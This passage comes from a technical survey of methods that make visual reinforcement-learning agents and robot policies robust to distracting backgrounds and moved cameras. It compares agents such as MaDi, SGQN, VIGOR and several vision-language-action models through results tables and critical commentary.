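Grooten and colleagues define a pixel as a distraction if changing that pixel alone never affects the optimal policy or its Q-values, and conclude that an optimal policy can do without such pixels. This holds only when one such pixel is hidden at a time. If a pole is five pixels wide, changing any one of them leaves the pole visible, so all five count as distractions. But hiding all five hides the pole. In practice, the critic's error guards against this because it depends on the whole masked image.

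The agents trained on clean images of six Control Suite tasks for 500,000 steps, with five seeds each. Their average returns were:

| Agent | Clean | video-easy | video-hard | Distracting Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 642 | 563 | 175 | 195 |
| DrQ | 891 | 763 | 179 | 297 |
| RAD | 816 | 698 | 187 | 216 |
| SODA | 552 | 497 | 213 | 150 |
| SVEA | 875 | 845 | 481 | 363 |
| SGQN | 789 | 778 | 626 | 473 |
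| MaDi | 865 | 863 | 664 | 459 |

(The last column is a zero-shot test at low intensity.)

MaDi had the best average score on both video tests, but it did not score best on every task. On video-hard, it was significantly better than the best competing agent on three tasks and significantly worse on two. On finger spin, for example, it scored 358 and SGQN scored 554.

### A trial on a real robot arm

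Grooten and colleagues also trained MaDi on a UR5, an industrial robot arm, with a camera attached to its tip. The arm had to move the camera towards a red circle on a monitor. The reward grew with the number of red pixels in view, with the most weight on those near the centre. Besides the images, the agent received the joint angles, the joint velocities and its own previous action. Each episode lasted six seconds, and a training run of 100,000 steps took about two and a half hours.

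The circle had a white background in training and one of five videos behind it in the test. The average reward per step over the last tenth of an episode, when the arm should have reached its target, was:

| Agent | White background | Videos | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 | 23% |
| RAD | 1.32 | 0.24 | 18% |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 | 40% |
| MaDi | 1.95 | 0.74 | 38% |

MaDi found the circle most accurately in both settings, but when the background changed, it kept about the same share of its reward as SVEA did. Its lead with videos therefore seems to come from having learned the task better, not from losing less reward. All the agents moved more slowly in front of the videos, and SAC and RAD rarely finished the task. The researchers chose videos without strong reds, so nothing in the background resembled the target, which made the test somewhat easier.

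### SGQN: teaching the critic where to look

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use masks only during training. Their agent, SGQN, computes a saliency map from the gradient of the Q-value with respect to each pixel. It keeps the pixels with the highest values, typically the top 2% to 5%, and sets the rest to zero. If M is this mask, the critic gets an extra loss

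L = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. The loss is small if the critic gives the same value when it receives only the salient pixels. A second loss trains the encoder on images blended with photographs. From the encoding of a blended image, a small decoder has to predict the mask of the clean original.

Each loss makes the other more effective. The first makes the saliency maps sharper, which gives the second better masks to predict, and the second gives the critic better features. On video-hard, plain SAC averaged 126 over five tasks. Adding the first loss alone raised this to 362, the second alone to 375, and both together to 747. Some of the gain from the second loss probably comes from the photographs, which were not used to train plain SAC.

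Atrey and colleagues showed that saliency maps can be misleading as explanations, but SGQN uses them to choose which pixels to hide during training. Its first loss penalizes any change in the value when the pixels outside the map are hidden. If a map misses something important, the critic can reduce this loss by no longer using the missing pixels, which would make the mistake permanent. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good maps from the start. It also needs a suitable fraction of pixels to keep, which depends on how much of the image the body fills, whereas MaDi has no such setting.

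It is unclear whether SGQN or MaDi is better. On the five tasks that both papers used, SGQN averaged 748 on video-hard in its own paper but only 611 in the MaDi paper, where MaDi averaged 632. SVEA's averages were almost identical in the two papers (468 and 461), so the tests were probably alike. However, SODA's scores differed even more than SGQN's (about 430 and 166), and in the MaDi paper it scored only 147 on the walker's standing task even on clean images.

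### When the mask hides too much

A mask on the input can fail completely, because nothing later in the network can recover what it hides. Grooten and colleagues saw this when they replaced overlay with "splice", an augmentation that uses colour thresholds chosen for each environment. The masks often looked cleaner, and the average on video-hard rose from 664 to 751. But some masks went entirely black, and others removed part of the agent's body. On the Distracting Control Suite, the average fell from 459 to 313. They don't know why the Masker sometimes produces black masks with splice.

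The critic's error should discourage a black mask, but the Masker has no separate objective for restoring the image. Once every pixel is close to zero, the signal for brightening the useful ones may also be very weak.

### Why reconstructing images wastes capacity

In preliminary runs by Grooten and colleagues, none of the agents learned well if the videos were present from the start of training. World models that reconstruct images have an additional problem in this setting.

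The Dreamer agents are the best-known agents that learn a world model. Dreamer's encoder turns each image into a latent vector, and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, predicts how this vector will change after each action. The actor and critic are then trained on sequences of predicted latent vectors. The world model is trained with three losses, which penalise errors in the predicted reward, differences between the predicted next vector and the encoder's output, and errors in a decoder's reconstruction of the image from the vector.

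Reconstruction gives a much richer signal than reward, since a 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers and the reward is a single number. But the reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally, and the background can fill more than nine-tenths of the image. A fixed background does little harm because the decoder can store it in its weights. A video background changes at every step, so the latent vector has to carry information about it.

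Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, trained Dreamer on the cheetah task with world models of half, normal and double size. On a plain background, size made almost no difference, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. With videos in the background, all three did much worse, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. The task had not changed, so the extra capacity probably helped by letting the models represent more of the background. Dreamer's reconstructions support this, since they reproduced much of the video but lost the outline of the cheetah's body.

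A world model trained to predict only the reward would not waste capacity on the background, but it would retain too little information for choosing actions. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid rewarded for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require the pose of the whole body.

### A second model for the distractors

Fu and colleagues' own agent, TIA, keeps the reconstruction loss but gives the background a model of its own. A task model and a distractor model each produce a latent vector and an image. A learned mask M then combines the two images:

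reconstruction = M ⊙ (task image) + (1 − M) ⊙ (distractor image)

The task model must also predict the reward. A small network learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's vectors, and the distractor model learns to produce vectors that make this prediction fail. The actor and critic use only the task model's vectors.

This division of labour can fail in two ways. The distractor model may learn nothing, in which case the task model reconstructs everything and TIA is no different from Dreamer. To prevent this, TIA also trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself. If that loss is too strong, the distractor model reconstructs the agent's body as well, and the policy is left without useful information. The risk is greatest early in training, when a random policy earns too little reward to show what is relevant. On the Control Suite, Fu and colleagues had to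 tune the balance for each task.

With driving videos in the background during training, TIA did better than Dreamer, DBC and DeepMDP on the running cheetah, the running walker and a standing hopper. It also did well when the distractors resembled the target. In one task, the agent had to move a blue block to a goal while other coloured blocks moved around. Dreamer's reconstructions often confused a yellow block with the blue one, while TIA's task model showed only the blue block and the goal.

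TIA transferred well to new background videos after training on videos, but when it was trained on random noise, its performance dropped once videos replaced the noise. The task model had learned to leave out only the kind of background it saw in training.

Denoised MDPs, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, also separates noise from the useful part of the latent state. It uses both reward and what the agent can control to do this.

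### World models without reconstruction

Another approach is to drop the decoder. RePo, from Zhu and colleagues, limits how much information the latent state contains about the image while preserving information about future rewards. Encoding a background video that doesn't help predict rewards would use some of this limited capacity, so training encourages the model to discard it. DreamerPro, from Deng and colleagues, replaces reconstruction with prototypes, which are learned reference vectors that group similar images. Its latent state must predict an image's group instead of its pixels.

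*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier et al., 2024) points out weaknesses in these approaches. Groups of similar images may not reflect the task, because that loss does not use reward. Methods that use reward need a lot of experience to learn what is relevant, especially if rewards are rare. Small objects are also a problem, because they contribute little to most losses even when the whole task depends on them.

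### Reconstructing only the relevant objects

Kim and colleagues keep the decoder but change its reconstruction target. Their agent, Segmentation Dreamer, receives the full image but learns to reconstruct a version that shows only the robot and the objects relevant to the task, with everything else blacked out. A designer chooses these objects. In simulation, the simulator can supply exact masks. Otherwise, a pretrained segmentation model can learn to produce masks from one to ten labelled examples.

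The agent needs masks only during training. It also tolerates mask errors better than an agent that receives masked images, because a bad mask corrupts one training target but doesn't hide anything from the policy. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on six Control Suite tasks, with masks from a segmentation model that had seen one example. The agent with masked targets scored 674 on average, and a version that also masked the input scored 578.

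Errors in the targets still matter. If a leg is missing from the mask, the model learns to draw the body without it, and the latent state may stop recording where the leg is. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second decoder that predicts the mask from the latent state. The segmentation model handles each frame separately, so its masks flicker, whereas the latent state also contains information from earlier frames. They ignore the reconstruction loss at any pixel that the segmentation model marks as irrelevant but the second decoder marks as relevant, so the model is not penalized for drawing a leg that disappears from the mask for one frame. Without this correction, the average fell from 674 to 563.

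Even an exact mask can omit something the agent needs if the designer chooses the wrong things to include. When trained with driving videos in the background and exact masks from the simulator, Segmentation Dreamer generally matched an ordinary Dreamer trained on clean images. The cheetah task was an exception. Its mask included the body but not the ground, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the agent needed to see the ground to judge when its feet would touch it.

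TIA, RePo, DreamerPro and TD-MPC2 were also trained with the same videos. Segmentation Dreamer did best overall, and DreamerPro came closest on the Control Suite. The difference was clearest on the cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, which none of the other agents solved, while Segmentation Dreamer nearly matched Dreamer on clean images. The comparison isn't quite even, since only Segmentation Dreamer received outside information about which objects matter. That information is easy to provide for a robot arm and a cup, but much harder for many video games.

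### VIGOR: errors that grow through the plan

All the world models above were trained with distractors present. In a zero-shot test, the model sees no distractor videos during training, so it wastes no capacity on modeling them, but the first unfamiliar image can disrupt its predictions.

Park and colleagues describe how this happens in TD-MPC2, the agent that VIGOR extends. TD-MPC2 has no decoder. At each time step, it encodes the current image and uses its dynamics model to predict the results of hundreds of action sequences, usually three steps long. It improves the most promising ones over several rounds and carries out only the first action of the resulting plan.

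A new background moves the encoding outside the range the dynamics model has learned to handle, so the model's first prediction is wrong. Each later prediction starts from the one before it, so the error can grow with every step. The planner then has to choose between futures that were predicted badly.

VIGOR makes three changes to training:

1. **Mixed augmentation.** Half of each batch gets only small random shifts. The other half gets shifts and is also blended with photographs.
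2. **Dynamics consistency.** Predictions that start from a blended image have to match the encodings of later images without the photographs.
3. **Encoder alignment.** The encoder has to give the shifted and the blended version of the same image vectors that point in the same direction. The loss is the one SODA uses.

If h is the encoder and d the dynamics model, the loss for the second change is

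L_DC = ‖d(ẑ, a) − h(x′_shifted)‖²

Here a is the recorded action and x′_shifted is the next image with only a small shift. Training treats the second term as a fixed target. At the first step, ẑ is the encoding of an image from the mixed batch. After that, ẑ is the model's own previous prediction, and the program compares each new prediction with the encoding of the actual next image. If a sequence begins with a walker behind a faint picture of a street, the model has to predict the walker's next few poses as if the street weren't there.

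Like SVEA, VIGOR pairs altered inputs with clean targets, but it does so across a whole chain of predictions rather than for a single value estimate.

### Which parts of VIGOR matter

Park and colleagues removed or changed each part in turn, using two Control Suite tasks and two from Robosuite, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The average returns under visual changes were:

| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
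|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 823 | 238 |
| No encoder alignment | 770 | 211 |
| No dynamics consistency | 734 | 111 |
| Neither loss | 627 | 79 |
| Shifts only | 690 | 113 |
| Photographs only, on every image | 399 | 149 |
| Shifts and photographs on every image | 516 | 189 |

Dynamics consistency matters most, especially on Robosuite, where removing it cut the return by more than half. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that aligning the encoder isn't enough when errors can grow from one prediction to the next. They may be right, but the consistency loss also trains the encoder, so removing it weakens both the encoder and the predictions.

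The row without either loss has exactly the same scores as plain TD-MPC2 on the same four tasks, so this version apparently lacks the photographs as well. The table therefore doesn't show how well TD-MPC2 would do with mixed augmentation and its ordinary losses.

Blending photographs into every image did worse than using shifts alone on the Control Suite, but shifts alone were the worst of the three simple strategies on Robosuite. Splitting each batch evenly between shifted and blended images was best on both. VIGOR scored 795 on the Control Suite and 179 on Robosuite with four times as many shifted images as blended ones, and 732 and 209 with twice as many blended images as shifted ones.

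Park and colleagues also argue that the robustness comes from consistency rather than a particular augmentation, because VIGOR still generalized well with random convolution or spectrum masking instead of photographs. But the choice of augmentation did matter. With random convolution, VIGOR generalized well to new colours and much less well to background videos, the same pattern as in SODA and SVEA.

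### Ten agents under seven kinds of change

The VIGOR study also contains the broadest recent comparison of methods. It is a zero-shot test with ten seeds per agent. Three of the agents are new here:

- **SimGRL** has no world model and trains on images blended with photographs.
- **HRSSM** is a version of DreamerV3 that replaces reconstruction with an objective based on bisimulation.
- **Dr. G** removes Dreamer's decoder. It uses contrastive losses to match both encodings and predictions across augmented images, and it also learns to predict the agent's actions.

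The table gives the mean return and the interquartile mean (IQM):

| Agent | Control Suite, mean | Control Suite, IQM | Robosuite, mean | Robosuite, IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 672 | 40 | 2 |
| Dr. G | 624 | 705 | 54 | 4 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 740 | 41 | 16 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 738 | 64 | 30 |
| HRSSM | 663 | 749 | 45 | 6 |
| SimGRL | 710 | 808 | 40 | 7 |
| SVEA | 726 | 816 | 83 | 39 |
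| SRM | 752 | 835 | 92 | 51 |
| VIGOR on DreamerV3 | 768 | – | 98 | – |
| VIGOR | 778 | 857 | 132 | 59 |

VIGOR beat all eight competing agents on every Control Suite task, but sometimes by very little (746.0 against SRM's 745.7 on the cart-and-pole). Its overall lead over SRM there is only 3.4%. On Robosuite, its mean is 44% higher than SRM's, but much of that lead comes from a minority of very good results, since the interquartile means are closer and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Some Robosuite tasks remain very hard, and no agent averaged more than 16 on fitting a nut onto a peg.

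Strong augmentation seems to matter more in this test than having a world model. SVEA and SRM have no world model, yet they beat all four earlier agents that have one. Removing the decoder didn't reliably help either. HRSSM and Dr. G both scored below DreamerV3 on Robosuite, even though DreamerV3 reconstructs every image. DreamerV3 never had to reconstruct a video in this test, so the result is consistent with the experiments that had videos in training.

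The comparison with DrQ-v2, which doesn't predict future states, gives some support to the idea that errors grow through the plan. On Robosuite, TD-MPC2 learned the clean tasks better than DrQ-v2, but the two scored about the same under visual changes, so TD-MPC2 lost more. But they also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to lengthen the plan and see whether visual changes do more damage. Park and colleagues trained VIGOR with plans of up to ten steps on two tasks, but they report only learning curves, which showed slower learning and similar final returns.

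The Control Suite averages cover seven kinds of change: body colour, background colour, background videos, camera position, and the position, colour and movement of the light. Background videos therefore make up a seventh of each average, and they are the only kind of change where VIGOR was not at or near the top. On the harder version, SimGRL did best, with a normalized score of about 0.79, while TD-MPC2 scored about 0.05. The camera changes do not include rotation, and every agent failed when the camera was rotated.

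Park and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, using published code for the competing agents. They left out methods that had no official code or whose published scores they could not roughly reproduce. The table does not include MaDi, SGQN or any bisimulation agents of the DBC type. HRSSM is the only agent in it that uses bisimulation, and its world model makes it very different from DBC.

Results from the version of VIGOR built on DreamerV3 suggest that a decoder can even be useful. This version beat the standard one on five of the six Control Suite tasks, but scored lower overall because of finger spin, where it averaged 458 with a standard deviation of 441. It also did better on the hardest background videos. When a photograph is blended into the input, the decoder is trained to reconstruct the scene without it. As in Segmentation Dreamer, the target leaves the distractor out, so the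 latent vector doesn't have to encode it.

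## Camera changes, and robot policies built on large pretrained models

An agent can cope with a new background by learning to ignore part of the image. A moved camera is harder because it also changes the pixels that show the agent and its target. The encoder has to recognize that two different arrangements of pixels show the same state. If it discarded everything that changed, it would also discard information the agent needs for the task.

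### One point seen from two cameras

Suppose a moved camera shows some point of the scene at pixel u, and the point's depth is D. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-VLA*, calculate where the original camera would have shown the same point:

x₀ = R (D K⁻¹ũ) + t
v = proj(K₀x₀)

Here ũ is the pixel's coordinates with a 1 appended, and the matrix K describes the moved camera's lens. K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction, and multiplying by D gives a point in space. R and t rotate and shift that point into the original camera's coordinates. K₀ describes the original lens, and "proj" divides by depth to give the pixel v.

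If the camera only turns on the spot, the translation t is zero and the depth D cancels in the division. One fixed warp of the image then undoes the turn, as long as everything important stays in view. If the camera changes position, the correction depends on the depth of each point, which a colour image does not give directly.

If a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels slides 20 cm to the right, a point at a depth of D meters moves 100 × 0.2/D pixels to the left in the image. That is 20 pixels for a gripper 1 m away, 10 for a cup 2 m away and 2 for a wall 10 m away. The small random shifts used in DrQ move the whole image by the same amount, so they don't prepare an encoder for motion that varies with depth.

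Camera changes can also make the image ambiguous. Sliding the camera 20 cm to the right changes how the gripper and cup appear in the image in the same way as sliding both of them 20 cm to the left. If nothing else is visible, the two situations look identical, even though the cup is in different places relative to the robot's base. This breaks the block assumption from the first section, that different states never produce the same image. A visible table edge can resolve the ambiguity, so the background becomes useful information.

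### VIGOR when the camera swings around the agent

VIGOR, the world-model agent trained to make consistent predictions from altered images, performed well when the camera moved without rotating. Park and colleagues also tested it with a camera that swings around the agent, rises and rolls. Each angle could reach 27 degrees on the easy level and 72 degrees on the hard one. The camera held its new pose for the whole episode in one version and drifted in the other.

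None of the agents had trained with such changes, and all of them, including VIGOR, failed to control the body reliably. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to geometry, because the new view foreshortens limbs and changes which parts appear in front. VIGOR trains on small shifts and blended photographs, neither of which resembles a view from the side. Some failures were unavoidable, because the cart and pole sometimes left the picture entirely.

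The result agrees with those from the Distracting Control Suite, where camera changes of up to 18 degrees halved the best agents' scores. Park and colleagues leave the problem open, but suggest encoders that represent geometry or world models that stay consistent across views.

### More cameras, real or synthesized

Most research on handling camera changes uses imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded demonstrations. All the results in this part and the next two come from imitation learning. They show that a network can learn to relate different views when given the correct actions, but not that an agent could learn this from reward.

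The simplest remedy is to record each demonstration with several cameras. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026), a policy trained on one view succeeded in 54% of trials from that view and in 5% to 7% from two others. A policy trained on five views succeeded in 66% to 77% of trials from the same three views. The five training views probably included the test views, so this is weaker evidence that the method helps with new camera positions.

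If only one camera recorded the demonstrations, an image generator can supply other views. *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (Tian, Wulfe and colleagues, 2024) replaces every frame of a demonstration with a generated image of the same moment from a random viewpoint and keeps the recorded action. The generator, ZeroNVS, needs only one image and no depth measurements.

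With small random changes to the camera, this raised success from 73% to 95% at lifting a block and from 17% to 36% at assembling nuts. Exact views from the simulator gave 100% and 51%, so the generated pictures lost some useful detail. The loss was larger when the test cameras could move up to 90 degrees around the robot. On a task with a hammer, success was 18% with the original view, 27% with ZeroNVS and 100% with exact views. Training ZeroNVS further on other simulated robot tasks raised its result to 52%. Pictures from an older and poorer generator, PixelNeRF, cut success at lifting the block to 45%.

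### Where is the camera, and where are the objects?

A policy that sees many viewpoints still has to work out where each picture was taken. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, give it this information directly. For every pixel, they add six numbers that describe the ray from the camera through that pixel:

r = (d, m), with m = p × d

The vector d is the ray's direction and p is any point on the ray. The choice of p doesn't matter, because (p + λd) × d = p × d for any number λ. Together, d and p × d are the ray's Plücker coordinates. They depend on the camera's pose and lens but not on what is in the picture.

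Jiang and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on six simulated tasks, with cameras spread over 180 degrees around the scene. Adding the rays raised average success from 25% to 35% for ACT, from 17% to 28% for Diffusion Policy and from 31% to 43% for SmolVLA. Without the rays, a policy needed several times as many training cameras to do equally well.

They also tested whether policies use the background to locate the camera. In one version of each task, the robot always stood in the same place on the table and floor. In the other, the positions of the robot and table varied, so neither the table nor the floor revealed where the camera was relative to the robot. ACT without the rays did worse in the second version on all six tasks. A policy can therefore learn to handle many viewpoints in one room by using landmarks, and then fail in another.

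Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* that a policy needs the positions of objects relative to the robot, but not the position of the camera. Their policy, VGP, divides the image into patches, measures the depth at the centre of each patch and converts it into a 3D position relative to the robot's base. It also assigns the gripper and the planned movements positions in the same coordinates.

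The network receives these positions through rotary encoding, which rotates parts of each vector by an angle proportional to the coordinate. The dot product of a vector rotated by θx and another rotated by θx′ depends on the positions only through x − x′. The network's attention layers use these dot products, so they can compare the positions of the handle and the gripper directly. Moving the camera doesn't change the difference between those positions.

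The main test was opening a cabinet by a small knob, learned from 989 demonstrations. The policies saw two views from behind the robot and one from its wrist. For the fixed setting, training and testing used the same camera positions. For the randomized setting, the two rear cameras had new positions in each demonstration and each test, drawn from one range. The last test used higher and more oblique positions outside that range. The scores show how far the policy opened the door, as a percentage of what the expert achieved:

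| Policy | Fixed | Randomized | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch positions in the image only | 59.1 | 39.5 | – |
| Camera rays added | 63.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Scene redrawn from standard views | 59.1 | 52.8 | 45.6 |
| Positions relative to the robot (VGP) | 69.1 | 64.4 | 51.4 |
| Point cloud (DP3) | 50.9 | 43.9 | – |

Nakura and colleagues found no improvement from the camera rays with randomized cameras, even on two of Jiang and colleagues' tasks. This conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' results, but several differences between the set-ups could explain it. For example, Nakura and colleagues also gave the policies the gripper's measured position and reported each policy's best checkpoint instead of an average over the last ten.

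VGP also had an advantage over the camera-ray method because it received depth measurements, so a fairer comparison is with the policy that used depth to redraw the scene from standard viewpoints. VGP beat that policy on the cabinet task and on moving a can (97% against 62%), but was slightly worse on a precise assembly task (29% against 32%).

The point-cloud policy, DP3, works directly on 3D points, and its score fell by only 7 points when the cameras varied. It still was not the best policy because it started from a lower score, even though the simulator gave it exact masks of the cabinet. It reduces the scene to 4,500 points, which removes fine detail, and its encoder has no large-scale pretraining on images.

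Compression mattered as much as position. When Nakura and colleagues compressed VGP's image features into one vector, its score with randomized cameras fell from 64 to about 34, while its score with fixed cameras stayed between 55 and 60. Replacing its pretrained encoder with a small ResNet lowered its score by only about 4 points. Most of the reinforcement learning agents in earlier sections also compress each image into one short vector, so they may have the same problem.

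VGP's weakness is its need for calibrated cameras and accurate depth. It tolerated realistic calibration errors of about 1 cm and 1 degree, but its performance fell as noise in the depth measurements grew.

### Matching movements instead of images

Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026), in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, use neither depth nor camera positions. Their method, VILA, gives similar vectors to similar *movements*, whichever camera filmed them. It has four steps:

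1. An inverse dynamics model compares two images from the same camera, up to ten time steps apart, and describes the change between them with a vector z, called a latent action.
2. A second model has to predict the encoding of the later image from the earlier image and z.
3. A contrastive loss pulls two latent actions together if the robot's recorded actions were similar, even if the images came from different cameras.
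4. Another network learns to predict z from the current image alone. It then serves as the encoder for the final policy.

The third step replaces the yes-or-no matches of ordinary contrastive learning with weights:

w_ij = exp(−d_ij/β) / Σ_ℓ exp(−d_iℓ/β)

where d_ij is the average squared difference between two action sequences and β sets how quickly the weight falls as they diverge. Two cameras that film the same movement have d_ij = 0 and get the largest weight.

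Jeong and colleagues placed 25 simulated cameras across 180 degrees horizontally and 30 degrees vertically. They trained on 10 of them and tested on the other 15, and then on 8 more outside the range. The table compares VILA with an ordinary ResNet pretrained on photographs. Both continued to train with the policy, and the numbers are success rates in percent:

| Task | VILA: seen / unseen / out of range | ResNet: seen / unseen / out of range |
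|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99.5 / 94.7 / 93.1 | 97.0 / 77.0 / 28.1 |
| Fit a square nut | 69.0 / 19.8 / 3.1 | 57.0 / 8.7 / 0.6 |
| Stack three blocks | 69.0 / 53.7 / 35.0 | 64.0 / 23.7 / 6.3 |
| Put a mug away | 56.8 / 27.9 / 11.9 | 55.5 / 9.7 / 2.5 |
| Load a coffee machine | 63.0 / 12.7 / 0 | 63.0 / 0.4 / 0 |

VILA helped most on the easier tasks. Loading the coffee machine requires precision, and VILA's success rate on it fell by four-fifths just from switching to unseen cameras within the range. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, which may have made precise tasks harder from any angle.

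The improvement comes mainly from the comparison of actions. On the lifting task, latent actions without that step reached 79.5% from unseen cameras, hardly better than the ResNet's 77%. The study also tested a policy with camera rays, which scored zero from unseen cameras on four tasks. But that policy rarely succeeded on those tasks even from its training cameras, so its scores are weak evidence about transfer.

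On a real robot arm, VILA placed a block in a cup in 63% of trials and in a drawer in 85%, compared with 3% and 0% for the ResNet. These camera changes were much smaller. The extra training views came from ZeroNVS and differed from the original by at most 5 degrees and 5 cm in each direction.

### Do large pretrained models have the same weakness?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text from the web, then train it on large collections of robot demonstrations. This training covers far more scenes than a Control Suite agent encounters, which might help VLAs cope with a moved camera.

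LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that Fei and colleagues built, tests this on simulated table-top tasks. They first examined ten models that had trained on the standard scenes. The success rates of six of them were:

| Model | Original | New camera | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
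| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

Averaged over all ten models, success fell by 62 percentage points with a new camera, 30 with new lighting and 23 with a new background. The differences are partly explained by how large each change was. The camera could move as much as 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance, though Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. The background changes replaced the textures of walls, tables and floors, which is much milder than putting a video behind the robot.

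Much of the difference between models comes from whether they use a camera on the robot's wrist. This camera moves with the gripper, so moving the room camera doesn't change its view. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 43 points higher with a wrist camera than without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the room camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. A good score on the camera test therefore doesn't prove that a model can interpret the room camera's new view.

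Pan and colleagues found the same weakness on a real robot. They trained three VLAs on five tasks and then moved the room camera, keeping it pointed at the table. The last column shows π0.5 with their own remedy:

| Camera moved by | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T | π0.5 + CoRe-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 96.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.4 m | 66.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 m | 50.0% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 93.3% |
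| 1.2 m | 23.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 83.3% |
| 1.6 m | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 83.3% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials. The robots usually still grasped objects well, but at the wrong time or in the wrong order. In one task, the robot had to open a basket before putting a tape measure in it. With the camera moved, it picked up the tape measure while the lid was still closed. At 1.6 m, 77% of π0.5's trials ended in this kind of error. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model relied too heavily on its wrist camera, which can't show the whole scene.

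CoRe-VLA measures depth, builds a coloured point cloud and redraws the scene from the original camera position, using the formula at the start of this section. A small network then repairs the blurred textures and colours. Without this repair, success at 1.6 m was only 50%. The VLA needs no further training, but the method can't recover surfaces hidden from the moved camera.

Newer models still do much worse with new cameras than with new backgrounds. On LIBERO-Plus, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 93.3% success with new backgrounds, 98.3% with new lighting and 69.7% with new cameras. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8% over all seven kinds of change in the benchmark, including 94.1% for backgrounds and 60.9% for cameras.

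Training aimed at camera changes can do much better. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same software generated the training scenes and the tests, so this is not a zero-shot result. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark's official protocol allows training only on the standard demonstrations.

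*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) fine-tunes a VLA to predict the same movement from different views of one state, and the improvement extended to camera positions missing from its training pairs. *G³VLA* (2026) adds geometric information, which helped more on new viewpoints than on familiar ones, with gains of 7.3 and 2.4 points in one comparison. VLAs' weakness to moved cameras can therefore be reduced, but general pretraining has not removed it.

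### Fine-tuning with pairs of images

The VLA results so far involve models that learned from demonstrations. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, study visual changes during reinforcement learning. They point out that a reward for completing the task doesn't tell the policy which visual changes matter. Their method, PAIR-VLA, fine-tunes a VLA with PPO and supplies this information through two altered versions of each image:

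- In o_same, the distracting objects are gone and the background is different, but the robot, target and plate are unchanged. The policy should act as before.
- In o_moved, the target object has a new position or orientation. The policy should act differently.

PAIR-VLA adds a loss for each version:

L_same = KL(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_same))
L_moved = −min(c, KL(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_moved)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Minimizing L_same keeps the actions alike, while minimizing L_moved pushes them apart until the divergence reaches the limit c. The total loss is L_PPO + αL_same + βL_moved, where α and β weight the two added terms.

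L_moved rewards any difference in the actions, including a wrong one. Only the ordinary task reward teaches the policy what to do about the moved object. This may explain why L_moved achieved little by itself. The table shows success rates for π0.5 on a simulated pick-and-place task, averaged over three runs:

| Training | New table texture | New lighting | New target pose | More clutter | Average |
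|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| PPO + L_moved | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| PPO + L_same | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| PPO + both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

L_same provided most of the improvement. It even helped with new lighting, which the altered images did not include. L_moved alone slightly lowered success with new target poses, even though it was meant to prepare the policy for them, but it helped when combined with L_same. With OpenVLA, the full method raised the average from 77.9% to 87.0%.

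For camera changes, Peng and colleagues used a second view of the same scene as o_same. Training covered camera rotations from 0 to 20 degrees, where PAIR-VLA and plain PPO both succeeded in about 70% of trials. At 24 degrees, just 4 degrees beyond the training range, PAIR-VLA's success rate fell by almost half, to 38%, and PPO's fell further, to 28%. At 28 degrees, the rates were 33% and 21%.

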